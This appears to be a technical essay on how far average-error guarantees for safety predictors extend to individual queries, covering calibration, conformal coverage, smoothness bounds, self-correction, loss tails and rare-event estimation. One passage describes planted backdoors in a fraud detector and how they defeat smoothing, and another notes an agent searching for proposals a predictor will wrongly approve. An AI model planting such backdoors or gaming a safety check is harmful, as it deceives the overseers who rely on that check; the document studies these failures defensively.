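A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, harm should follow 5% of the queries for which it returns 0.05. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a chosen collection, such as questions about water, about children and about poisons. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) traces the idea to work on algorithmic fairness by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018). The 2025 paper also shows that most proposed versions of conditional coverage similarly require coverage to be correct after weighting the queries by each function in some family.

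The guarantee weakens as groups become rarer. Training may limit each group's contribution to the average calibration error, but the error within the group is bounded only by that limit divided by the group's mass. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves a bound on coverage errors that depends on the group's mass in the same way. With 100,000 calibration cases, a 95% target and 95% confidence, one of the bound's three terms alone allows an error of 8.9 percentage points in a group with 10% of the mass and 89 points in a group with 1%. Calibrating separately on the 1,000 cases in the smaller group would limit the excess miss rate to about 4 points. For separate groups, much of the difficulty therefore comes from the general bound rather than a lack of data.

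Multicalibration does not limit the excess loss on each query, even in a large group. Suppose half the proposals in a group are certain to cause harm, the other half are certainly harmless, and the predictor returns 0.5 for all of them. The predictor is perfectly calibrated within the group, but its excess loss is 0.69 nats on every proposal. Checking calibration on subgroups that separate harmful proposals from harmless ones would expose the error, but only if someone thinks to include those subgroups and they contain enough cases.

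### Limiting how much coverage varies

Lee and Ren propose a guarantee between marginal and conditional coverage. Let m(x) be the probability that the set for query x misses the answer. Marginal coverage limits the mean of m(x) to α. Their guarantee limits the mean of m(x)^k to α^k, which implies that at most a fraction (α/t)^k of queries have a miss rate of t or more. With α = 0.1, the share of queries with a miss rate of at least 20% is at most 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

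Guarantees for k of 2 or more are hard to obtain because most queries have only one outcome. If we record a miss as 1 and a success as 0, the outcome for a query x averages m(x). Its square also averages m(x), rather than m(x)², because 0 and 1 are their own squares. The product of two independent outcomes for the same query does average m(x)². Developers can get such pairs if they can rerun a simulator for each query, but historical records usually don't contain them.

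Lee and Ren address this by considering neighbourhoods instead of single queries. Their method draws neighbourhoods at random and assigns two calibration cases to each. It then chooses a threshold using products of the paired outcomes, weighted by how close each case is to the neighbourhood's centre. This gives an exact guarantee about the miss rates of most neighbourhoods, without assuming anything about the distribution. A neighbourhood can still contain a few queries that the sets almost always miss.

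In *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to minimise the average squared difference between m(x) and α. Their method searches for the weighting of queries under which coverage is furthest from its target, then adjusts the sets to reduce that gap. Unlike most earlier methods, it can change the shape of a set as well as its size. If it reduces the average squared difference to 0.0004, then by Markov's inequality the miss rate differs from its target by 10 percentage points or more on at most 4% of queries.

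Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, divide the error in conditional coverage into three parts. The first comes from estimating the score that ranks possible answers, and the second from having finitely many calibration cases. The third is the mismatch between the threshold the method aims for and the right one for the given input. In the pressure example, a single threshold of 0.6 bar may be too small at night and too large by day, however many cases the utility collects. Methods can reduce this mismatch by adjusting the score for how uncertain the prediction is at each input, or by calculating local thresholds. Min and colleagues give conditions under which the total error then shrinks to zero as the data grow.

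### Testing for uneven coverage

Developers can test for failures of conditional coverage even though they can't rule them out. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, train a classifier to predict from the input whether the prediction set will contain the answer. If coverage is 95% at every input, no classifier can have a lower expected log loss than one that always returns 0.95. Any improvement on held-out data is therefore evidence of uneven coverage. The expected improvement is a lower bound on the average excess log loss of always predicting 0.95, which measures how uneven coverage is.

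They tested this on artificial data with eight input features, only one of which affected the noise. The sets had a 90% target, but their true coverage differed from it by 9.8 percentage points on average. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier method estimated this gap at 9.1 points. A common method that divides inputs into clusters gave an estimate of only 1.6 points, almost the same as its 1.4-point estimate for sets with perfect conditional coverage. Another method, which searches for the worst slice of the input space, indicated a failure for both kinds of sets.

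On eight real datasets, the best classifiers also detected about twice as much uneven coverage as the clustering method. The experiments used tables of numbers and categories. For text, Braun and colleagues suggest using a strong text classifier. Finding no uneven coverage is weak evidence that coverage is even, because a classifier can detect only failures that follow a pattern it can learn. If the sets miss on scattered queries that never repeat, the test data may look the same as if every query had a 5% chance of a miss.

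## Assumptions that turn average error into error at every input

The average error can be small even if the error on an isolated query is large, so a guarantee for every query needs an assumption that links each query to others. The most common is smoothness, which means that similar queries have similar errors. A large error on one query then implies fairly large errors on its neighbours, and a small average limits how many queries can have such errors.

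### From one large error to a cube of errors

Suppose each query is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, such as rescaled pressures and flow rates. Let g(x) be the size of the predictor's error on query x, such as the gap between its probability and the reference probability, and for now let ε be the average of g(x). The distance between two queries is the largest difference in any one of their numbers (the sup norm). The argument needs two assumptions:

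- The error changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- The density of queries is at least c everywhere, so a region of volume V contains a random query with probability at least cV.

Now suppose the error at some point x₀ is h. At any point within a distance of h/(2L), the error has fallen by at most h/2, so it is still at least h/2. These points form a cube with sides of length h/L and a volume of (h/L)^d. If the cube lies inside the space of queries, it contributes at least c × (h/L)^d × h/2 to the average, so ε is at least that large. Solving for h gives

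h ≤ (2εL^d/c)^(1/(d+1))

The table applies this to an error in probability, with c = 1. The middle columns use ε = 10⁻⁶.

| Dimension d | Largest error, L = 1 | Largest error, L = 10 | ε needed to keep every error below 0.1, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0045 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.21 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.30 | vacuous | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 0.88 | vacuous | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰² |

The result gives a strong guarantee in one dimension. But in a hundred dimensions, an average error of 0.000001 still allows an error of 0.88 on a single query, because a cube with sides of 0.88 has a volume of only about 0.000003.

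The proof gives slightly loose limits because it counts only half the height of the peak. The worst possible error function is a pyramid that falls from h to zero at the maximum rate. For a peak at the centre of the space, using the whole pyramid lowers the limits for 1, 10 and 100 dimensions to 0.001, 0.19 and 0.46, which are the lowest that the same assumptions allow. At a corner, where most of the pyramid lies outside the space, the limits are 0.0014, 0.35 and 0.91. Corners matter because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional cube is close to its boundary.

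For log loss, the same steps work if the gap in probability is smooth. By Pinsker's inequality, a gap of at least h/2 means an excess loss of at least h²/2, so the exponent becomes 1/(d+2). With the usual average excess loss of 0.01 nats and L = c = 1, the predictor's probability can be off by 0.27 in one dimension, 0.46 in three and 0.72 in ten.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The smoothness assumption applies to the error, so it usually requires both the predictor and the reference to be smooth. If the reference probability changes by at most 2 per unit of distance and the predictor's by at most 3, their gap changes by at most 5. A developer can calculate a limit on the predictor's rate of change from its weights (though it may be far too high), but nobody can calculate one for the reference. A pipe may hold at every pressure up to some threshold and burst just above it, in which case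 the true probability of harm jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite L exists.

The density assumption fails wherever operators rarely ask questions. In one dimension, if the density near an unusual pressure is 0.0001 instead of 1, the limit there rises from 0.0014 to 0.14. If the density is zero, the proof gives no limit. But the proof uses the density only inside the cube around x₀, so a developer who knows that a query lies in a well-tested region can use the density there. This is one of the few ways to get a different limit for each query.

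Dimension weakens the guarantee most. It causes the same problem when a developer tries to learn a function accurately everywhere instead of deducing accuracy from an average. A developer can predict a function with L = 1 to within 0.1 at every point by observing it at the centres of cubes with sides of 0.2 and giving each query the value at the nearest centre. This takes 5 observations in one dimension, about 10 million in ten and about 10⁷⁰ in a hundred.

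### Learning a network accurately everywhere

One might hope to need fewer observations if the truth is itself a neural network of known size. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, prove that in general this doesn't help. They study ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The target can be any such network with d inputs, K layers of up to 3d units, and no coefficient larger than w. A learner may choose its sample points one at a time, in the light of earlier answers, and may use randomness. To guarantee an error of at most a at every input, it needs at least

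(Ω/(32da))^d samples, where Ω = w^K (3d)^(K−1)/48

For 15 inputs, 7 layers, w = 2 and a = 1/1024, this is about 10¹⁶⁰ samples. The number of samples needed for a small mean squared error would grow only polynomially with d.

The proof uses networks of this size that are zero everywhere except for a narrow spike in one small cube. Any m sample points leave some cube with a volume of roughly 1/m empty, and a learner whose samples are all zero can't determine whether that cube contains a spike. Its average error is tiny either way because the cube is so small. The coefficients limit how tall a spike of a given width can be. If the absolute values of the weights in each layer may sum to at most 2, the same example gives a trivial lower bound of less than one sample, and the exponential growth appears only at much finer accuracies.

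Berner and colleagues also trained networks to imitate randomly generated ones, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was clearly above the average error throughout, and with one input the largest error seemed to stop improving as the samples increased. In the worst case with 100 samples, the largest error was 0.0027 and the average 0.00024, because the target had spikes that fell between the samples. In another example, a network learned a wavy curve from 1,000 samples with an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. The slope of that curve never exceeds 34. If the network's slope also stays within 34, L is at most 68 and the cube argument limits the error to 0.62, more than three times the largest error observed.

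These are worst-case results. For every learner there is some network that it learns badly, but Berner and colleagues leave open whether a typical network is this hard to learn. They also point out that some families of functions are easy to learn at every input. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below m.

### Data with fewer dimensions

A common reply is that real data don't fill the space used to represent them. A photograph may consist of 150,000 numbers, but most combinations of those numbers look like static, and the photographs people take may vary in far fewer ways. If queries lie on a smooth three-dimensional surface inside a much larger space, the proof applies on that surface, with density measured along it. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and L = c = 1, the limit is then about 0.04, even if each query consists of thousands of numbers.

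This recovers a useful guarantee if the dimension is about three, but at ten the limit is already 0.30. The guarantee also covers only queries on the surface, since the density is zero elsewhere. An agent that searches for a proposal the predictor will approve has no reason to stay on the surface. An operator would therefore want to check that each new query lies on it, but that check is also a prediction and can be wrong.

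### Distance between sentences

For language, it is unclear how to define distance. "The change will harm someone" and "The change will not harm anyone" are nearly the same string, but if the first has a probability of 0.05, the second has a probability of 0.95. The argument could still hold, because it requires only the error to be smooth. A predictor that returns 0.05 and 0.95 has no error on either sentence, but one that ignores the word "not" and returns 0.05 for both has an error of 0 on the first and 0.9 on the second. A wrong digit in a pipe's number could have the same effect.

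The density assumption also fails for distances based on words. With a 50,000-word vocabulary, a 20-word sentence has about a million neighbours that differ from it by one word. Nearly all of them are nonsense that no operator would type, so even a large error on every neighbour would hardly change the average.

A developer could instead define two queries as close when the predictor's internal representations of them are close. The predictor is then smooth more or less by definition, but the truth is not smooth if the representation places a safe schedule next to a dangerous one. A distance under which the truth is always smooth would have to separate those two schedules, and constructing it requires much of the knowledge that the predictor was supposed to provide.

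### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. They are direct evidence against the assumption of smooth error in image classifiers, where distance between inputs is easy to define. Berner and colleagues list them, along with hallucinated details in reconstructed medical scans, among the instabilities that arise when a model is accurate on average but not at every input.

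A linear model shows how they arise. Suppose a classifier adds up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, to get the log-odds of its answer. If every pixel changes by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, in the direction of its weight's sign, the log-odds rise by 150,000 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9, which is enough to move a probability from 0.05 to 0.95. People would see no difference, so the right answer stays the same and L has to be at least 0.9 × 255, or about 230. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the log-odds by only about 0.015, so testing on noisy images would suggest that the model is very smooth.

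Such inputs can be even harder to rule out when someone has planted them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector with 90% accuracy. The seller has built in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the seller can trigger. Every fraudulent return has some trivial edit that makes the model classify it as honest, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St." Goldwasser and others showed in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography. In those cases, a buyer can't establish by inspection or testing that the error is smooth.

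Randomized smoothing addresses part of the problem by adding random noise to many copies of an input and combining the model's answers, so a small change to the input can't change the result much. But a smooth predictor can still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, and smoothing then returns the corrupted answer. The corruption would barely affect the model's measured accuracy, because in ten dimensions a cube with sides of 0.2 contains about one in ten million uniformly distributed queries.

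### Correcting a program with its own answers

For some functions, a predictor that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on every input, in any number of dimensions. The method queries the predictor at random inputs, where the average guarantee applies, and calculates the answer for the original input from the results, without using answers for nearby inputs.

Suppose a program finds the last digit of numbers below 1,000 but is wrong on 2% of them, including 637. To find the last digit of 637, we can pick a uniformly random number below 1,000, say 912, and subtract it from 637 modulo 1,000, which gives 725. The program returns 2 for 912 and 5 for 725, and 2 + 5 = 7. Subtracting a uniformly random number from 637 modulo 1,000 gives another uniformly random number, so each call has a 2% chance of an error, even if an adversary chose 637 because the program fails on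 it.

The two numbers depend on each other, but the union bound doesn't require independence. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so here it is at most 4%. Repeating the procedure 11 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 1.6 in a million.

A function is random self-reducible if one can calculate its value at any input from its values at random inputs. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) gives a simple example due to Lipton, in which a program P that should return its input unchanged is replaced by P(x + r) − P(r) for a random r. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld developed a general method of self-correction from this idea, and *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains it for remainders, multiplication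 and other arithmetic. For modular multiplication, the corrector splits each factor at random into two parts and makes four calls to the program. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of inputs, all four calls are right with probability at least 3/4 whatever the original input, so taking the majority answer over repeated runs makes an error unlikely at every input.

### Random points on a line

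Low-degree polynomials are the most important case. Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, trace the construction to Beaver and Feigenbaum, and credit Lipton with first stating it for polynomials. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree k in many variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime p larger than k + 1, and a program computes f correctly except on a fraction δ of inputs. To find f(a), Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Lecture 16*, proceed as follows:

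1. Pick a random point b and consider the line of points a + tb.
2. Run the program at t = 1, 2, and so on up to k + 1.
3. Find the one polynomial in t, of degree at most k, that passes through those k + 1 answers.
4. Evaluate it at t = 0, where the line passes through a.

For example, let f(x, y) = xy modulo 101, which has degree 2, and let a be (3, 4). If b is (5, 2), the points a + tb for t = 1, 2 and 3 are (8, 6), (13, 8) and (18, 10). The correct values there are 48, 3 and 79. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at t = 0 is three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 144 − 9 + 79 = 214, which is 12 modulo 101, the correct value of f(3, 4), without the program having to evaluate f at that point.

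For any fixed t other than zero, a + tb is uniformly random whatever a is, so the program is wrong there with probability at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of an error at any of the k + 1 points is at most (k + 1)δ. With δ = 2% and k = 10, that is at most 22%, and a majority vote over enough random lines makes the chance of a wrong final answer as small as we like. At k = 30, the bound is 62%, which no longer guarantees that a simple majority vote will work.

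The number of variables doesn't appear in this bound. In *Lecture 14*, Rao (2020) applies it to the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. The permanent is a polynomial of degree n in n² variables and is believed to be extremely hard to compute. A program that is wrong on at most 1/(3(n + 1)) of matrices can still be used to compute the right answer for every matrix with probability at least 2/3. For a 10 × 10 matrix, which has 100 variables, the program can be wrong on about 3% of inputs.

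If the program may decline to answer but never answers incorrectly, the corrector doesn't need to take a vote. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) begins with this case, for programs that multiply a vector by a fixed matrix. Even if the program declines on most inputs, the corrector can return the first reconstruction it completes, because every answer it receives is right.

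### From exact arithmetic to learned models

Learned models work with real numbers and small errors, which makes correction harder. Goldwasser and colleagues adapt the method to remove backdoors without finding them. They assume that the true answers are close to a linear function of n inputs and that queries are uniform over a convex region. Splitting a query x into u and x − u no longer works, because x − u may fall outside the region and its distribution depends on x. Instead, they draw two points on a line with x, each uniformly distributed over the region on its own. They fit a line to the model's answers at those points and compute its value at x, then repeat this several times and take the median.

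The random points are usually far from x, so extending the line magnifies small errors. To guarantee an answer within 0.1 of the truth at every query in 100 dimensions, the model has to be within 0.1/(20 × 100) = 0.00005 on most queries. If the model's average error is 10⁻⁶, Markov's inequality shows that at most 2% of queries have a larger error than that, which is few enough for the median to work. Every corrected answer is therefore within 0.1 of the truth, whereas the cube argument gave a limit of 0.88 for the same average error and dimension.

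Unlike smoothness, this assumption restricts only the true function. The model can be arbitrarily jagged, even by an attacker's design, as long as it is accurate on most queries, which the developer can check by sampling. But the assumption is very strong. For a polynomial of degree k, the magnification is of order (nk²)^k, which is already about 700 million before constants when n = 100 and k = 3. Goldwasser and colleagues show that roughly this growth is unavoidable in a closely related problem. They also give a method for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, again with uniformly distributed queries.

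Many functions have no such structure. Feigenbaum and Fortnow prove that NP-complete problems, such as finding a route through many cities within a budget, have no random self-reduction whose queries are all chosen in advance, unless a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory is false. Even for polynomials, the set of allowed inputs matters. *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids* (2017) points out that the classical methods depend on symmetries that a grid lacks. If every coordinate must be 0 or 1, for example, a point such as a + 2b is usually not a valid query.

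### Consistency among claims

A world model's answers should also satisfy exact relations. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, paraphrases have equal probabilities, and the probability of "A and B" plus that of "A and not B" equals the probability of A. Could a developer use these relations to correct a bad answer, as one can use a polynomial's values at other points on a line to correct a wrong value?

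Logical relations between queries can expose errors. If a predictor returns 0.05 for "the change will harm someone" and 0.6 for "the change will harm no one", the answers sum to 0.65 instead of 1, so at least one is off by 0.175 or more. The developer can establish this for these particular queries without knowing the correct answers. Relations can also correct mistakes that depend on wording. If a predictor has an independent 10% chance of failing on each phrasing, the median over 11 paraphrases is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

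Comparing phrasings does not correct an error they all share. If the records never mention a corroded pipe, the predictor may give harm a probability of 0.05 in all 11 phrasings and give every negation 0.95. Self-correction works for polynomials because each query it makes is typical, whatever the original query was. But the negation of a rare question about contaminated water is also a rare question, so a low average error does not ensure an accurate answer to either.

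No choice of relations from probability theory can solve this. Suppose two sets of probabilities both satisfy every such relation and differ only on queries that bear on the corroded pipe, and the predictor returns the first set. A corrector that can only query the predictor gets the same answers whichever set is right, so it must fail in one of the two cases. Polynomials avoid this problem because two different polynomials of degree k agree modulo p on at most a fraction k/p of inputs. With k = 10 and p = 1,009, that is less than 1%, so only one polynomial can match the predictor on most inputs.

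Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's tests for programs address a similar gap. As Warmbrand explains, one test checks that a program for remainders gives answers that add up correctly on random inputs. A program that always returns zero would pass, so a second test checks that adding 1 to the input adds 1 to the answer. The second test uses a fact about the remainder function that does not follow from consistency alone.

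A world model would similarly need facts that connect rare queries to common ones. In a water network, for example, the flow into a junction equals the flow out, so where four pipes meet, answers about three well-monitored pipes determine the flow in the fourth. If each of those answers is off by at most 1 litre per second, the calculated flow is off by at most 3, even if the predictor's direct answer about the fourth pipe is useless. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes software that searches for relations that allow self-correction by running a program on random values, fitting candidate formulas and verifying them formally. The verification needs an exact definition of the function, which exists for a remainder or a flow rate but not for "harm".

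## How losses are spread across examples in trained networks

Few of an operator's questions have an exact relation that could correct a bad answer, so the operator still depends on bad answers being rare. For a given average excess loss ε, how rare they are depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which describes how quickly the share of queries above a given excess loss falls as that loss rises. An exponential tail divides this share by the same factor with every extra 0.1 nats, while a power law does so only with every doubling of the loss, so very large losses remain fairly common.

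The generalized Pareto distribution covers both cases. The share of queries with an excess loss of t or more is

(1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The mean is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1. As ξ approaches zero, the share becomes exp(−t/σ), which is an exponential tail. The table compares three predictors with the same average excess loss, 0.01 nats.

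| Excess loss | Exponential tail (ξ = 0) | Power law (ξ = 0.5) | Power law (ξ = 0.8) | Markov's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 nats or more | 14% | 11% | 6.4% | 50% |
| 0.1 nats or more | 0.0045% | 0.83% | 0.96% | 10% |
| 0.5 nats or more | 2 × 10⁻²⁰% | 0.038% | 0.13% | 2% |
| Level that one query in a million exceeds | 0.14 nats | 10 nats | 158 nats | 10,000 nats |

With a failure threshold of 0.02 nats, the predictor with the exponential tail fails most often. At 0.5 nats it almost never fails, while the other two fail on about 380 and 1,300 queries per million. The 1,300 failures of the predictor with ξ = 0.8 account for a third of its average excess loss. Clipping would cap the worst failures at 6.9 nats but would not reduce the number of failures.

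### Estimating a tail from a test set

Developers can estimate ξ from the largest losses alone. Haxholli and Lorenzi (2023) describe the standard method, peaks over threshold, in *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions*. It relies on a theorem that, for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution.

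Pickands' estimator of ξ uses three of the largest losses. With 100,000 test queries, a developer might take the 100th, 200th and 400th largest. The estimate is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the upper gap (between the 100th and 200th) to the lower gap (between the 200th and 400th). For the exponential predictor in the table, the three losses are typically 0.069, 0.062 and 0.055 nats, so the gaps are equal and the estimate is 0. For the predictor with ξ = 0.5, they are typically 0.306, 0.214 and 0.148 nats, so the upper gap is 1.41 times the lower one and the estimate is 0.5.

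With a true ξ of 0.5 and these three losses, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. That range runs from a nearly exponential tail to one with ξ close to 1, where the mean becomes infinite. Haxholli and Lorenzi point out that the average over a test set is always finite, even if the true mean is not.

A finite sample can also make a heavy tail look light. Haxholli and Lorenzi give the example of an equal mixture of a heavy-tailed distribution and a normal distribution with a large mean. Suppose half of all queries have losses like those of the ξ = 0.5 predictor, and the other half have normally distributed losses with a mean of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 0.1. In 10,000 tests, there is about a 75% chance that none of the heavy-tailed losses exceeds 1.3 nats. Nearly all of the largest losses then come from the normal half,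 so the tail looks light. In a billion uses, however, about 12,000 queries would have a loss above 2 nats, nearly all of them from the heavy-tailed half.

Haxholli and Lorenzi study this problem when the training set varies. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the loss over all possible training sets has the same ξ as the loss for the training set with the heaviest tail. Their method therefore estimates ξ separately for each training set instead of pooling the losses, which improved on the standard method in their experiments. They also found evidence of power-law tails in model predictions and a link between heavier tails and overfitting.

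Evidence from other networks is mixed. In Kwa and colleagues' tests, reward-model scores for chat responses appeared to have a light tail. But *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes fitting a normal distribution to the outputs of small language models and finding that it missed the tails. Parulekar and Liu modelled the internal activations of small language models with Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. Replacing it with a normal distribution made their method's typical error about five times as large. None of these studies measured excess loss, so a developer can't use them to choose a column in the table.

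In image recognition, "long-tailed data" means datasets in which a few classes have many images and many classes have very few, as in *DirMixE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Such data need not produce a heavy tail of losses. For example, a network that gives equal probabilities to 100 classes for every image from a rare class has a loss of 4.6 nats on each of those images. Yang and colleagues argue that a low mean error is not enough when the class frequencies in use are unknown. They train a group of models to limit both the mean error and its variation across many possible sets of frequencies.

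### Bad predictions and bad luck

The losses in a test set also reflect luck, but for yes-or-no questions, luck can account for only a limited share of large losses. If a predictor returns the true probabilities, its loss is s nats or more only when the correct answer had a probability of e^(−s) or less. When s is above 0.69, at most one of the two answers can be that improbable, so this happens on at most a fraction e^(−s) of queries. The limit is 0.67% of queries for losses of 5 nats or more, and 0.0045% for losses of 10 nats or more. If a large test shows clearly more than this, some of the loss was avoidable. For a language model that chooses between 50,000 tokens, the same argument gives a limit 50,000 times higher, which is above 100% and so rules nothing out when s is below 10.8.

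In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network's own probabilities can separate avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. They altered two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so that 20% of the training images were rare or unusual and another 20% had random labels. More data can reduce a network's errors on the unusual images, but not on the randomly labeled ones. By the end of ordinary training, the network gave low probabilities to the recorded labels in both groups, and these probabilities could not be used to tell the groups apart.

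The groups separated when the researchers randomly flipped and cropped the images during training, most clearly when they did this only to the 20% of images with the lowest probabilities, after three initial rounds. The network then learned many of the unusual images, while the mislabelled ones stayed at the bottom of the ranking. Flipping a photograph of a horse doesn't change the right label, but it is less clear how to produce new versions of a question about a valve schedule.

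### Facts that appear once in training

Rare facts are a major source of avoidable error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) studies arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from other facts. Its lower bound on the error rate uses the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, we should expect a base model (one trained only to predict text) to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

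The bound comes from facts that never appeared in training. Suppose a randomly chosen question is about a particular person with probability μ. The chance that this person appears exactly once in N training examples is Nμ(1 − μ)^(N−1). Summing over all people and dividing by N gives the expected singleton rate, the sum of μ(1 − μ)^(N−1). The chance that a new question is about someone who never appeared is nearly equal to this, the sum of μ(1 − μ)^N. This way of estimating the unseen share goes back to Alan Turing. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the model can only guess it, and a random guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

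The exact theorem has three correction terms. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With a million examples, the limit is 7.7% minus δ, and with 10,000 it is vacuous.

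The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/W and how often those answers occur in the training data. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large if the training text usually states a date. Minimising log loss tends to bring δ close to zero, because otherwise scaling these probabilities up or down would lower the loss. Later training often has other objectives, so the bound applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 in which the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

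A much stronger general bound is impossible, because a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, constructs such a model, which memorises its training facts and mixes in random unseen ones at a suitable rate. A general bound must hold for this model too, even though it would be a poor language model.

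A predictor that returns probabilities can represent its uncertainty about an unseen birthday by giving each date a probability of 1/365. Its excess loss is then ln 365, or 5.9 nats, against the truth, but zero against a posterior that has no information about the date. If 20% of questions are about unseen people and the predictor gives the correct date with certainty for everyone else, its average excess loss against the truth is 1.18 nats, all of it from queries with the same loss. Missing information about rare facts can therefore cause many large errors without producing a heavy tail.

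### Errors on easy questions

Models can make errors even when the question contains the information needed to answer it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the models themselves, assuming their training data were similar.

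Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

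A model's score on single tries does not determine how consistent it is. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and gets four tries at each question. If it always fails on the same 3% of questions, it is right all four times on the other 97%. If it has an independent 3% chance of failing on every try, it is right all four times on only 88.5% of questions. As with paraphrases, asking several times can correct only the random failures.

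The five best models each succeeded at least once in every family, but they failed on some close variants. These failures are evidence against assuming that similar queries have similar errors.

The exam does not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so the results may also have little bearing on a predictor that reads only text. The tail of log loss depends on how confident the models were in their wrong answers, which the exam does not measure because it only marks answers right or wrong.

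### Probabilities too small to sample

Random testing is unlikely to find failures that happen once in a billion queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate such probabilities in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a harmless one, in which the model's most likely next token was a particular token. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as English words chosen at random.

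Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually find no examples of a given target token.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that make the event more likely. If an input is 1,000 times as likely in the search as in the original distribution, each success counts as 1/1,000. A version that adjusts each input token separately did better on the smaller models, and one that accounts for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

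Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each of the model's final internal activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method would be accurate if the two parts were independent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than fitting a normal distribution. The normal fit was barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

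Results also depend on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton penalise an estimate by x − ln x − 1, where x is the true probability divided by the estimated one. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a score that remains finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

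Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion is about as likely as 30 coin tosses landing heads in a row, but estimating a probability of one half 30 times is much easier. The methods make different kinds of error, and under roughly equal penalties this one had an advantage for the one-layer and four-layer models but tied with quadratic logit decomposition for the two-layer model.

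| Method | Typical error for very rare events |
| --- | --- |
| Importance sampling | Often returns zero because the search finds no example |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Too high, especially for the rarest events |
| Splitting into more common events | Less bias, but accuracy varies more between target tokens |

Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain when they are very small, because an event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

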